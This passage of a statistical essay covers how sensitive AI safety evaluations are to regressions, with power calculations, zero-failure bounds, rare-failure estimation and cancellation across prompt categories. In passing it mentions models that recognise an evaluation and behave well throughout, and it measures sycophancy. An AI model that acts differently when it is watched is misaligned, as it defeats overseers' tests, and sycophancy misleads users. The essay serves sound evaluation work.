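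Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by their 14 subjects, or about 859 questions per group. Across nine comparisons between models adjacent in the ranking, the median correlation was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.9. In one comparison, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, which raised the estimated number of questions needed to detect a 6.6-point gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the whole test contains. The gap came mostly from particular subjects, so the result depended heavily on which subjects the test included.

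The same would be true of a regression confined to one kind of harm. The calculation treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range of possible subjects, so how much weight to give it depends on what the developer wants to conclude. A developer concerned only with a fixed list of harm categories has less reason to make this adjustment, but still needs it for variants of the same request within a category.

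### How sensitive recent evaluations are

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report MDEs, and most are much larger than the regressions discussed so far. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated them for MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, using paired differences between nine models. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average MDE ranged from 0.7 points for summarising conversations between doctors and patients to 9.2 points for recognising racial bias in medical answers. The racial bias benchmark, which is the closest to a safety evaluation, was the least sensitive. The MDEs alone don't support the paper's claim that the differences between models are significant, because each observed difference still needs its own test.

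*Capable but Careless* (2026) measured how often computer-using agents leaked private information. Its main comparisons had 117 cases per group and a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 11.7 points, calculated for an unpaired test. The paper treated results for individual kinds of failure, some with as few as 18 cases, as descriptive and did not test them.

Lin's video study shows how unreliable a small test set is for measuring a small difference. On all 900 questions, one method of choosing frames scored 1.2 points higher than evenly spaced frames, which was not significant. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the same results. The difference reversed in 35.8% of them and was significant in only 2.8%. On the 200 questions used during development, 37 results flipped between correct and incorrect, giving a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 8.5 points. Papers in this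 field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

Papers define the MDE differently. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compared AI agents on 60 tasks per benchmark, with and without an added controller. The exact test needs at least six flips, all in one direction, to reach significance, so the paper gives an MDE of six out of 60, or 10 points. But a controller that improved 10% of tasks and harmed none would produce six or more flips only about 56% of the time. By the usual standard of 80% power, the MDE is about 13 points. The paper's other figures are clearer. The test would detect a true gain of 5 points 7.9% of the time, and detecting that gain with 80% power would require 157 tasks.

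The opposite confusion is to treat the MDE as a threshold that a result must pass. Kotawala divides the number of questions a benchmark has by the number needed for 80% power if the true gap equalled the observed one. When this ratio is below 1, the gap counts as "unresolved". That was the case for 11 of 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less, and for four of the nine MMLU-Pro comparisons. Pairing had already helped. For the 40 leaderboard comparisons, an unpaired calculation would have called for a median of 2.15 times as many questions. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

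The ratio is useful for judging whether a benchmark is large enough, but a low ratio is a poor reason to dismiss a regression. The observed gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors to reach a ratio of 1, whereas 1.96 is enough for significance. The 20-flip result has a p-value of 0.007 and a ratio of 0.92, so a developer could label it "unresolved" and ignore good evidence that the update made the model less safe. Kotawala says that a low ratio does not overturn a p-value. *SudoBench* advises caution about significant results smaller than the MDE, but that caution should mainly apply to the estimated size of the effect, which a small test tends to exaggerate.

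Running many tests raises the MDE further, because a developer needs a stricter significance level to limit false alarms. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden biases in models' decisions on job, loan and university applications, typically testing 30 to 190 possible biases per model. With 1,600 pairs and a 20% flip rate, they calculate an MDE of 3.1 points at the usual 5% significance level and 4.6 points at the 0.1% level.

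This problem arises whenever a safety evaluation reports results by category. Suppose a developer splits the 1,000 prompts evenly into ten kinds of harm and divides the 5% significance level by ten, to 0.5%. In the 48-flip result, each category would have about five flips. A category would need at least nine, all in the same direction, to reach significance on the exact test.

### Setting the target before the run

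A minimum detectable effect (MDE) is most useful when the developer can still change the evaluation. Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated theirs before running any model. They had planned to measure unequal refusals with 30 pairs of requests, but raised the number to 50 after finding that 30 could detect only extreme bias. They also committed to reporting the smallest effect the design could have detected alongside every finding of "no evidence of an effect".

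Fixing the target early also makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result. Otherwise, a developer who finds no significant change could see that the MDE is 1.9 points and decide that only rises of 2 points or more matter. The target should be based on the harm a regression would cause. For example, a rise of 0.4 points would mean 4,000 more unsafe responses per million requests like those in the test set. If that is unacceptable, 1,000 prompts are too few, and the developer can know this before running the evaluation. Deciding how much worsening to accept is a related problem that requires a non-inferiority margin and has its own sample-size formula.

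Another way to judge an MDE is to compare it with the starting level. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents trading in markets, simulated its analysis many times to find the MDE for each null result. In its hardest setting, the typical MDE for prompting the agents to act strategically was 0.36, about half the usual error of 0.69, and the study considered that null result informative. In an easier setting, the MDE was 0.38, larger than the usual error of 0.28, so the study called that null result uninformative and drew no conclusion from it.

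### Why power from the observed effect adds nothing

After a null result, calculating the test's power to detect the change it actually measured only restates the p-value, as Greenland and colleagues caution. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the "observed power" of a result z standard errors from zero is the probability that a normal variable centred on z exceeds 1.96 (plus a usually negligible chance of a significant result in the wrong direction). The 48-flip result is 1.73 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.083 and an observed power of 41%. Any other result with the same p-value would have the same observed power, regardless of the number of prompts.

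A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of 50%, so every non-significant result has an observed power below 50%. Calling a null result "underpowered" in this sense afterwards only repeats that it was not significant. Observed power can also mislead readers who trust null results more when power is high. If one evaluation gives a p-value of 0.06 and another gives 0.90, their observed powers are 47% and 5%. These readers would find the first result more reassuring, although it contains stronger evidence of a change.

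Card and colleagues advise against the practice for these reasons, but it continues. *Capable but Careless* reports power above 99.7% for its four main comparisons, calculated from the observed effects. One of them compared leak rates of 14% and 98%, a difference so large that no power calculation was needed to show the study could detect it.

Recalculating the MDE after the run is different, provided that the developer uses only the observed flip rate and the number of prompts, not the observed net change. This corrects a poor guess about the flip rate, and Lin obtained the 8.5-point figure this way.

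### What the confidence interval adds

The MDE describes an evaluation's design, so readers need the confidence interval to see which changes the result rules out. A report of "no significant change, with an MDE of 1.9 points" may lead readers to think the evaluation ruled out any rise of 1.9 points or more. That is wrong for the 48-flip result, whose 95% interval reaches a rise of 2.6 points. The interval extends beyond the MDE because the measured change was itself a rise of 1.2 points.

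The interval can also let a developer exclude a regression smaller than the MDE. If 21 of the same 48 flips had been for the worse and 27 for the better, the MDE would still be 1.9 points, but the interval would run from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 0.8. The developer could then reasonably exclude a rise of 1 point.

Comparing a test's minimum detectable effect (MDE) with its confidence interval can also reveal a mistake in the power calculation. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover when their tools fail without warning, reports MDEs of 17 to 23 points for its null results and rightly warns that these results do not show equivalence. One comparison of 114 paired runs found a difference of zero, with an MDE of 17 points and a 95% interval from −5.3 to +5.3 points. That interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points and an MDE of about 7.5, so the published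 MDE probably did not account for the pairing. The comparison was more than twice as sensitive as the paper reported, but it was still too small to detect a change of a few points.

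## Rare failures and evaluations that observe no harm

The 1,000-prompt example has an unsafe rate of 4%. On many kinds of request, current models fail much less often, and some evaluations find no unsafe responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a harmless rate of 100% on 300 election-related prompts that violate the company's usage policy. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't capture the uncertainty in such a result, because it is zero whenever the observed unsafe rate p is zero, even though 300 prompts are too few to determine the true rate exactly.

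### The rule of three

If the true unsafe rate is p and the prompts are independent, each prompt gets a safe response with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

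Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of it to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero use the rule when the sample is larger than 30.

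For the 300 election prompts, the bound is 1%, so zero observed failures is compatible with up to 10,000 unsafe responses per million similar requests. Anthropic reports 99.33% for Claude Fable 5 on the same prompts, or two failures in 300. The two models could easily be equally safe, since two differing outcomes that both favor the same model give an exact two-sided p-value of 0.5.

The bound covers only failures that the judge would recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a drug study reports none. The rule also requires n to be the number of independent prompts. In another test of Opus 5, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and the model refused 89% of the time. If it had refused all 610 attempts, the bound for new requests of this kind would have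 been closer to 3/61 (4.9%) than to 3/610 (0.5%).

Comparing the bounds of two versions can mislead. If the old version gave no unsafe responses to 10,000 prompts and the new one gave none to 1,000, their bounds are 0.03% and 0.3%, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the size of the tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent, and that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism in each. If a developer tests 100 prompts in each of ten categories and finds no failures, the bound for each category is 3%. The average of those bounds is also 3%, while pooling the 1,000 responses gives a bound of 0.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* instead recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the clean result with earlier knowledge and keeps the full range of plausible rates.

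### Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%

Suppose an update doubles the unsafe rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the new version repeats every old failure, so every prompt that flips goes from safe to unsafe. This is the easiest case for a paired test, but a two-sided exact test still needs at least six flips to reach significance. Only one prompt in 1,000 flips, so 6,000 prompts would produce six flips on average but fewer than six about 45% of the time. To get at least six flips in 80% of evaluations, the developer needs about 7,900 prompts, which would produce 7.9 flips on average. A one-sided test needs five flips, which takes about 6,700 prompts for the same 80% chance.

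If the two versions failed on unrelated prompts, about 0.3% of labels would flip, and by the MDE formula the developer would need about 23,500 prompts. With only 1,000 prompts in the easy case, the developer would expect one worsening flip and would have a 14% chance of seeing no unsafe responses from either version, despite the doubling.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and a version fine-tuned to write more secure code. Their test asks for code that compares two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand responses from each model typically contain no failures. This puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on both failure rates, but it does not show whether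 fine-tuning made failures rarer. It took a few hundred thousand responses to find that out by counting failures directly.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

A clean result can still be evidence of safety. Kaur measures its strength by comparing two hypotheses: that the unsafe rate is at a worrying level p, or at an acceptable level r × p, where r is usually 0.5. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

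Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

The new odds of the worrying rate are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, no failures in 520 requests gives a ratio of 0.07. Starting from even odds, the probability of the worrying rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

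The reason is that rare failures usually stay out of sight whether or not the rate is acceptable. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given unsafe rate would pass without a single failure:

| True unsafe rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
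| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a developer wants Λ to be no higher than some threshold τ, the number of prompts has to be at least about −ln τ/(p(1 − r)). Solving for p instead, with N as the largest affordable number of prompts, gives a boundary rate:

p_min ≈ −ln τ/(N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and the modest requirement that a clean result halve the odds, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. If the worrying rate is lower, a clean result on 100,000 prompts doesn't meet the requirement, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

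The boundary depends on the budget and on the threshold, which Kaur derives from how bad each wrong decision would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, should require a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure if the worrying failure rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

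By the same formula, a modest-sized benchmark can support a meaningful claim about common harms. If the worrying rate is 1%, observing no harm on 138 prompts halves the odds that the model has that rate, and observing none on 458 prompts cuts those odds tenfold. AdvBench is large enough for both, so Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless.

However, even a model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would get through 458 prompts without a failure in only 10% of evaluations, compared with 1% of evaluations at the worrying rate. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance how to interpret a few failures too. One unsafe response in 520 would still favour the acceptable rate over the worrying one, at which about five would be expected.

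### The audit of eight evaluation suites

Comparing two versions' unsafe rates is harder than putting an upper limit on one version's rate. In Kaur's audit, a one-sided test for a halving of the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% had 14.9% power on XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% on HarmBench (400), 22.6% on AdvBench (520) and 59.3% on SafetyBench (2,100). Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per version, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. A regression from 0.5% to 1% would be equally hard to detect.

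Kaur used only the number of prompts from each suite, and the suites with the lowest and highest power do not measure harmful responses. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that reveal excessive refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

The audit also assumes that the two versions answer separate samples of prompts. A paired comparison, in which both answer the same prompts, could need far fewer. If halving a 1% failure rate changes 0.5% of labels, all in the same direction, a one-sided exact test needs about 1,350 prompts instead of 3,700, and 2,100 prompts would give it about 98% power. A set as small as AdvBench would still give only about 12% power, because it would yield 2.6 changed labels on average and the test needs five. If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, pairing has no advantage at any sample size.

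### Independent trials and a fixed scoring rule

Kaur's boundary rate also depends on the prompts being independent. At any given unsafe rate, related prompts make a clean result more likely, so that result is weaker evidence of safety. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came from templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would make them equivalent to about 150 independent prompts.

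Published results often omit the data readers need to calculate how often individual responses are harmful. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. Readers can't calculate the rate per response without knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

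The same problem arises with human testers. If an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A model that recognises the evaluation and behaves well throughout is a more extreme case, because every prompt then tests the same decision.

The boundary calculation also assumes a fixed scoring rule, and a stricter judge will find a higher unsafe rate in the same responses. Anthropic describes its grading of Claude Fable 5.1 as deliberately conservative, to detect more kinds of failure. The judge flagged many responses that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. Such grading can raise the measured rate of a harm above the boundary rate, but the evaluation then counts a different event. Developers can't use a precise estimate of how often a model gives too much detail about drugs to bound how often it gives dangerous instructions,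 unless they can show that the two rates rise and fall together.

### Borderline prompts

A developer can also observe more failures by choosing prompts that the model only just refuses. Suppose all the failures in the doubling example come from borderline requests, which make up 1% of the prompts. The old version fails on 10% of them and the new version on 20%. If the developer tests only borderline requests, a tenth of the labels change, and the test needs about 80 prompts instead of 7,900.

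Such prompts can be hard to find. When Claude models scored almost perfectly on the standard tests, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas. It disguised the intent of the harmful ones and added elaborate justifications to the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the new harmless prompts, compared with 0.04% of the standard English ones. But the disguised harmful prompts did not make Claude Opus 4.6 fail more often. It responded unsafely to 0.82% of them, compared with 0.89% of the standard English ones.

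The size of the new set was more useful than its difficulty. With 70,000 harmful prompts, Anthropic found a statistically significant difference: Opus 4.6 was less safe than Opus 4.5, which had an unsafe rate of 0.72%. The company attributed the significance largely to the number of samples and saw no meaningful safety difference in its qualitative analysis. A few hundred prompts would almost certainly have given a null result.

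Testing on borderline prompts makes it harder to estimate how often failures happen in real use. The rates of 10% and 20% correspond to 0.1% and 0.2% overall only if borderline requests are 1% of traffic. If they are 3%, the overall rates are three times as high. Such a test also misses regressions on any other kind of request. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one mix of prompts doesn't limit how high the unsafe rate could be on another, unless some assumption links the two. In Kaur's measurements, benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be more similar to real attacks than to ordinary messages.

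Selecting prompts on which the old version failed biases the comparison. Some of those failures happened by chance, so the old version would fail less often on a second run, and so would an equally safe new version on its first. Unless the developer also reruns the old version, the update will look like an improvement.

A high failure rate also doesn't make a test informative by itself. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One unsuccessful attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a worrying rate of 0.1%. If the attack instead succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable model, an unsuccessful one is less than a fifth as informative.

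Some methods make failures artificially common and then calculate the original rate. Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between the word probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models to push the model away from its safety training. They then estimate how quickly failures become rarer as the push is reduced. With about 1,000 labelled responses, far fewer than direct measurement would need, the method can estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000. The estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement in 37 of 41 cases, but an error of that size could hide a doubling of the failure rate after an update.

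*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead steers the model's internal activity towards harmful responses and reweights the results. Stronger steering produces more failures but also makes the model less like the one being tested. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by sampling only from the original model and devoting more of the sampling to partial responses that seem likely to end in failure.

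### From a small rate to many events

Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. Suppose an update doubles an unsafe rate from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. An evaluation with 2,100 prompts would find no failures 98% of the time before the update and 96% of the time after it. Over 100 million requests of the same kind, the expected number of unsafe responses would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. (To apply this to a real service, the developer needs to know how common such requests are, for which estimates from representative traffic, such as OpenAI's, are useful.)

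For the most serious harms, even one failure may matter. If request i has probability pᵢ of an unsafe response, the probability of at least one unsafe response in n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). At the old rate of 1 in 100,000, this probability exceeds 99.99% after a million requests.

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures before release. They estimate each test query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour and extrapolate from the ten highest values. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Developers can use these forecasts to judge whether a rare failure is likely to appear in deployment, but the forecasts are too coarse to show whether an update has doubled the failure rate.

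## How averaging over prompts cancels opposite changes

McNemar's test gives every prompt the same weight, whatever its subject. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 prompts in the 48-flip result concern self-harm. The flips could then divide like this:

| Prompts | Worsening flips | Improving flips | Net change | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on self-harm | 16 | 2 | +7.0 points | 0.001 |
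| 800 on other subjects | 14 | 16 | −0.25 points | 0.86 |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 18 | +1.2 points | 0.11 |

The update made the model clearly less safe on self-harm and made almost no net difference elsewhere. A developer who tests only the total gets a null result.

### The net change as a weighted sum

Suppose the prompts fall into k types. Type j makes up a share w_j of the set, and its own net change is d_j, its worsening flips minus its improving flips, divided by its number of prompts. The net change over all prompts is then

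w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k.

In the example, the average change is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 1.2 points. Most of the reduction from 7 points comes from dilution, because self-harm prompts are only a fifth of the set and their regression adds just 1.4 points to the average. The 0.25-point improvement on the other prompts cancels another 0.2. Those 800 prompts also contribute 30 flips that are nearly all noise, so McNemar's statistic falls from 10.9 for self-harm alone to 3.0 for the whole set.

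More prompts can overcome dilution but not cancellation. With ten times as many prompts and the same proportions, there would be 300 worsening flips and 180 improving ones, which is very strong evidence of a regression. But if the other subjects had 28 improving flips instead of 16, the original totals would be 30 and 30. McNemar's statistic would then be zero for a set of any size with the same proportions, even though the self-harm result would be just as bad as before.

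Pairing results by prompt doesn't prevent this cancellation. If an update makes flips in either direction equally likely, the null hypothesis of McNemar's test is true, so a nonsignificant result is correct. The developer tested for an overall change, but the harm is limited to some of the prompts.

A paired test can even report a significant improvement. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to show less gender bias and then checked them for other kinds of bias. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half of the questions are ambiguous: the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct choice is "unknown". On questions about physical appearance, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 3.0 points overall, with a p-value of 0.017 on McNemar's test. But its accuracy had risen by 20.3 points on the unambiguous questions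 and fallen by 14.3 points on the ambiguous ones. The training seems to have made the model readier to name a person, which helps when the text supports an answer and produces unfounded judgements when it doesn't. The same model had smaller but significant losses on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability, again with significant gains in the totals. (The results for the Qwen model are less trustworthy, since one of the published p-values is 1.611.)

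### How Simpson's paradox differs

Paraschou and colleagues' result is an example of cancellation, though they describe it as Simpson's paradox. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison comes out one way in every group and the opposite way in the total. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a university department that admits a larger share of both its science applicants and its humanities applicants than another department does, but a smaller share of its applicants overall. This can happen only because the two departments have different mixes of applicants.

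When two versions answer the same prompts, each type of prompt has the same weight in the sum above for both versions. If results got worse on every type, the total would get worse too. So if the total hasn't changed, there may be a regression on some types, but not on all of them.

Comparing live traffic before and after an update can produce Simpson's paradox. Suppose 10,000 conversations before the update include 9,000 routine ones, 1% of them unsafe, and 1,000 risky ones, 10% of them unsafe. The overall unsafe rate is 1.9%. After the update, the rates rise to 1.2% and 12%, but only 500 of the next 10,000 conversations are risky. The overall rate falls to 1.74%, so the update looks like an improvement even though the model has become less safe on both kinds of conversation. Changing the test set between releases can cause the same error.

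### How the mix of prompts sets the answer

Even with a fixed set of prompts, the result depends on how many of each type the developer included. In the balanced version of the example, the unsafe rate rises by 7 points on self-harm prompts and falls by 1.75 points on all others. The net change is zero because self-harm prompts make up 20% of the set. If they made up 10%, the same update would appear to lower the unsafe rate by 0.9 points. At 40%, it would appear to raise it by 1.75 points.

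Ordinary benchmarks are also sensitive to this choice. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 of them with five families of models. Removing questions from over-represented subjects changed the total score substantially on benchmarks where models did much better in some subjects than in others, and little elsewhere. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found pairs of models with total accuracies within 5 points of each other but strengths in different categories.

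Weighting by real traffic gives the best estimate of how many more unsafe responses users will receive, but it counts all unsafe responses as equally bad and gives very little weight to rare requests with severe consequences. A developer can use traffic weights for the total and still refuse to let an improvement on mild insults offset a regression on self-harm.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's handling of different kinds of harm can change separately. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) identified a general harm signal in models' internal activity and further signals specific to particular categories of harm. The specific signals also affected whether a model refused. An update could plausibly weaken one specific signal while leaving the general one intact, though the study did not test updates.

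### Harmful and harmless requests

The most predictable cancellation is between harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. An update that makes a model refuse less often will usually do worse on harmful requests and better on harmless ones. Some test sets contain both and count the share of prompts handled correctly, so the two changes offset each other.

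*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a set of this kind, with 375 harmless requests and 125 harmful ones. It measured how safety scores change when developers put a model inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and combines the results. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits each request into sub-questions, has the model answer them separately, and then has it assemble a final answer. Under map-reduce, the share of harmless requests that GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, and the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 correctly refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. A single model with both changes would handle 75 more harmless requests correctly and 14 fewer harmful ones. Its combined score would rise by about 12 points even though its unsafe rate on harmful requests would triple.

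Reporting the unsafe rate on harmful requests separately from the refusal rate on harmless ones avoids the problem. Many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, such as a chemistry question that could come from a student or a poisoner. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) therefore gives separate results for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts.

### Opposite changes on individual questions

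Opposite changes can cancel even at the level of single questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two pairs of small open-weight models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli borrowed a method that psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved. It divides the change in a question's score by the standard error of that change, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96. For the Qwen pair, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably deteriorated, so the net gain was much smaller than the change in either direction. Individual changes were also large, typically nine answers in ten among the Qwen questions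 that changed. For the Llama pair, the paper gives two conflicting sets of counts, about 220 improvements against 206 deteriorations and 321 against 270, but both show the same pattern.

Part of this is regression toward the middle. In the Llama pair, of the 454 questions that the old version answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none deteriorated. Of the 187 it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Scores that start near 0% or 100% have little room to move except toward the middle. Cacioli's detailed analysis strengthens the pattern by leaving out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, so any remaining question that the old version never got right must have improved at least slightly.

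But regression toward the middle should affect all subjects similarly, and the two model families got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 had only about two improvements for every three deteriorations in physics, and Qwen 3 had four for every five in law. Each had more improvements than deteriorations in the other three subjects. A law firm that switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher total would have got a model that was worse at law.

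Cacioli cautions that the 254 deteriorations observed for Qwen were within the range of chance, because 95% of random shuffles of the version labels gave no more than 299. But the numbers fit a procedure that swaps all ten answers to a question together. That would keep the number of changed questions at 560 and randomise only the direction of each change, so about 280 would deteriorate in a typical shuffle. The less common direction will always have fewer than 280. Like McNemar's test, the check tests whether the changes balance, and it can't show that the 254 deteriorations were noise.

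Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a more suitable check on larger models. They ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times on each of 900 questions in knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. A question counted as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant. To calibrate this, they pooled the two compared models' answers to each question and randomly reassigned them between the models, which removes any real change in that question. At least 95% of these shuffles produced no false changes.

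Xu and Wu compared three upgrades on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, some questions reliably improved and others reliably regressed. In the six comparisons where the total score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of questions reliably regressed. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, with 11.3% of questions improving and 8.3% regressing. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were neither perfect nor hopeless, so these shares would be lower on an easier set.

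Changing the instructions around a model has similar effects. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had one model rewrite another's standing prompt. On 49 questions about hearsay evidence, one rewrite corrected eight answers and broke nine, so the number of correct answers fell by one. They also cite research by Ma and colleagues on using hosted models to detect toxic text, which found that in 87.9% of the cases where an update raised total accuracy, it also made some correct predictions wrong.

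None of these studies measured unsafe responses to harmful requests, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to safety tests. But cancellation is a worse problem in safety tests because the old version handles most prompts safely every time. An update can only add failures on those prompts and fix failures on the few that the old version fails. Fixing a handful of old failures can therefore offset new ones on prompts that used to be reliable.

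### Sycophancy in five models

The same arithmetic applies when a study averages over models. Gringras gave five models 500 questions that test for sycophancy. In each question, the user describes their background or opinions, and the model chooses between an answer that would please that user and one that would not. The table shows how often the models chose the non-sycophantic answer.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
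|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 points |

The pooled change is not significant (corrected p = 1.0). A company that uses only Opus 4.6 could not tell from this result that it could expect a 16.8-point loss.

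The pooled figure also depends on which models are in the pool. Gringras reported pooled gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points for the scaffolds in an earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The paper's October 2026 version leaves out 2,000 responses that were recorded under Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older Gemini model, and 66 faulty GPT-5.2 records. The pooled gain for map-reduce fell to 0.4 points, but the changes for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 stayed the same.

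Gringras found a further cancellation when looking for the cause. In 945 cases, the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Of these responses, 154 became sycophantic and 95 stopped being sycophantic. In the other 1,528 cases, 176 became sycophantic and 241 stopped. The change is significant in both groups by McNemar's test, but in opposite directions. When the groups are combined, 330 responses got worse and 336 improved, a net change of 0.24 percentage points.

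This split is weaker evidence than a split by subject, because it depends on what the model wrote after the change. A model that was going to please the user anyway may be more likely to mention the user's views. Developers should define categories by features of the prompt, which are the same for both versions.

### Testing each category

The simplest remedy is to run McNemar's test within each category, as in the first table. With many categories, the developer also needs a way to reach one decision from all the results. Kübler and colleagues propose three one-sided tests for combining results from several benchmarks, which work equally well for categories of prompts.

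- The pooled test adds up all the flips and applies McNemar's exact test to the totals.
- The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each category and takes the highest value. It then simulates every flip as a fair coin toss, many thousands of times, and counts how often the highest simulated value is at least as large.
- Fisher's method calculates a one-sided p-value for each category, adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If nothing has changed, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per category.

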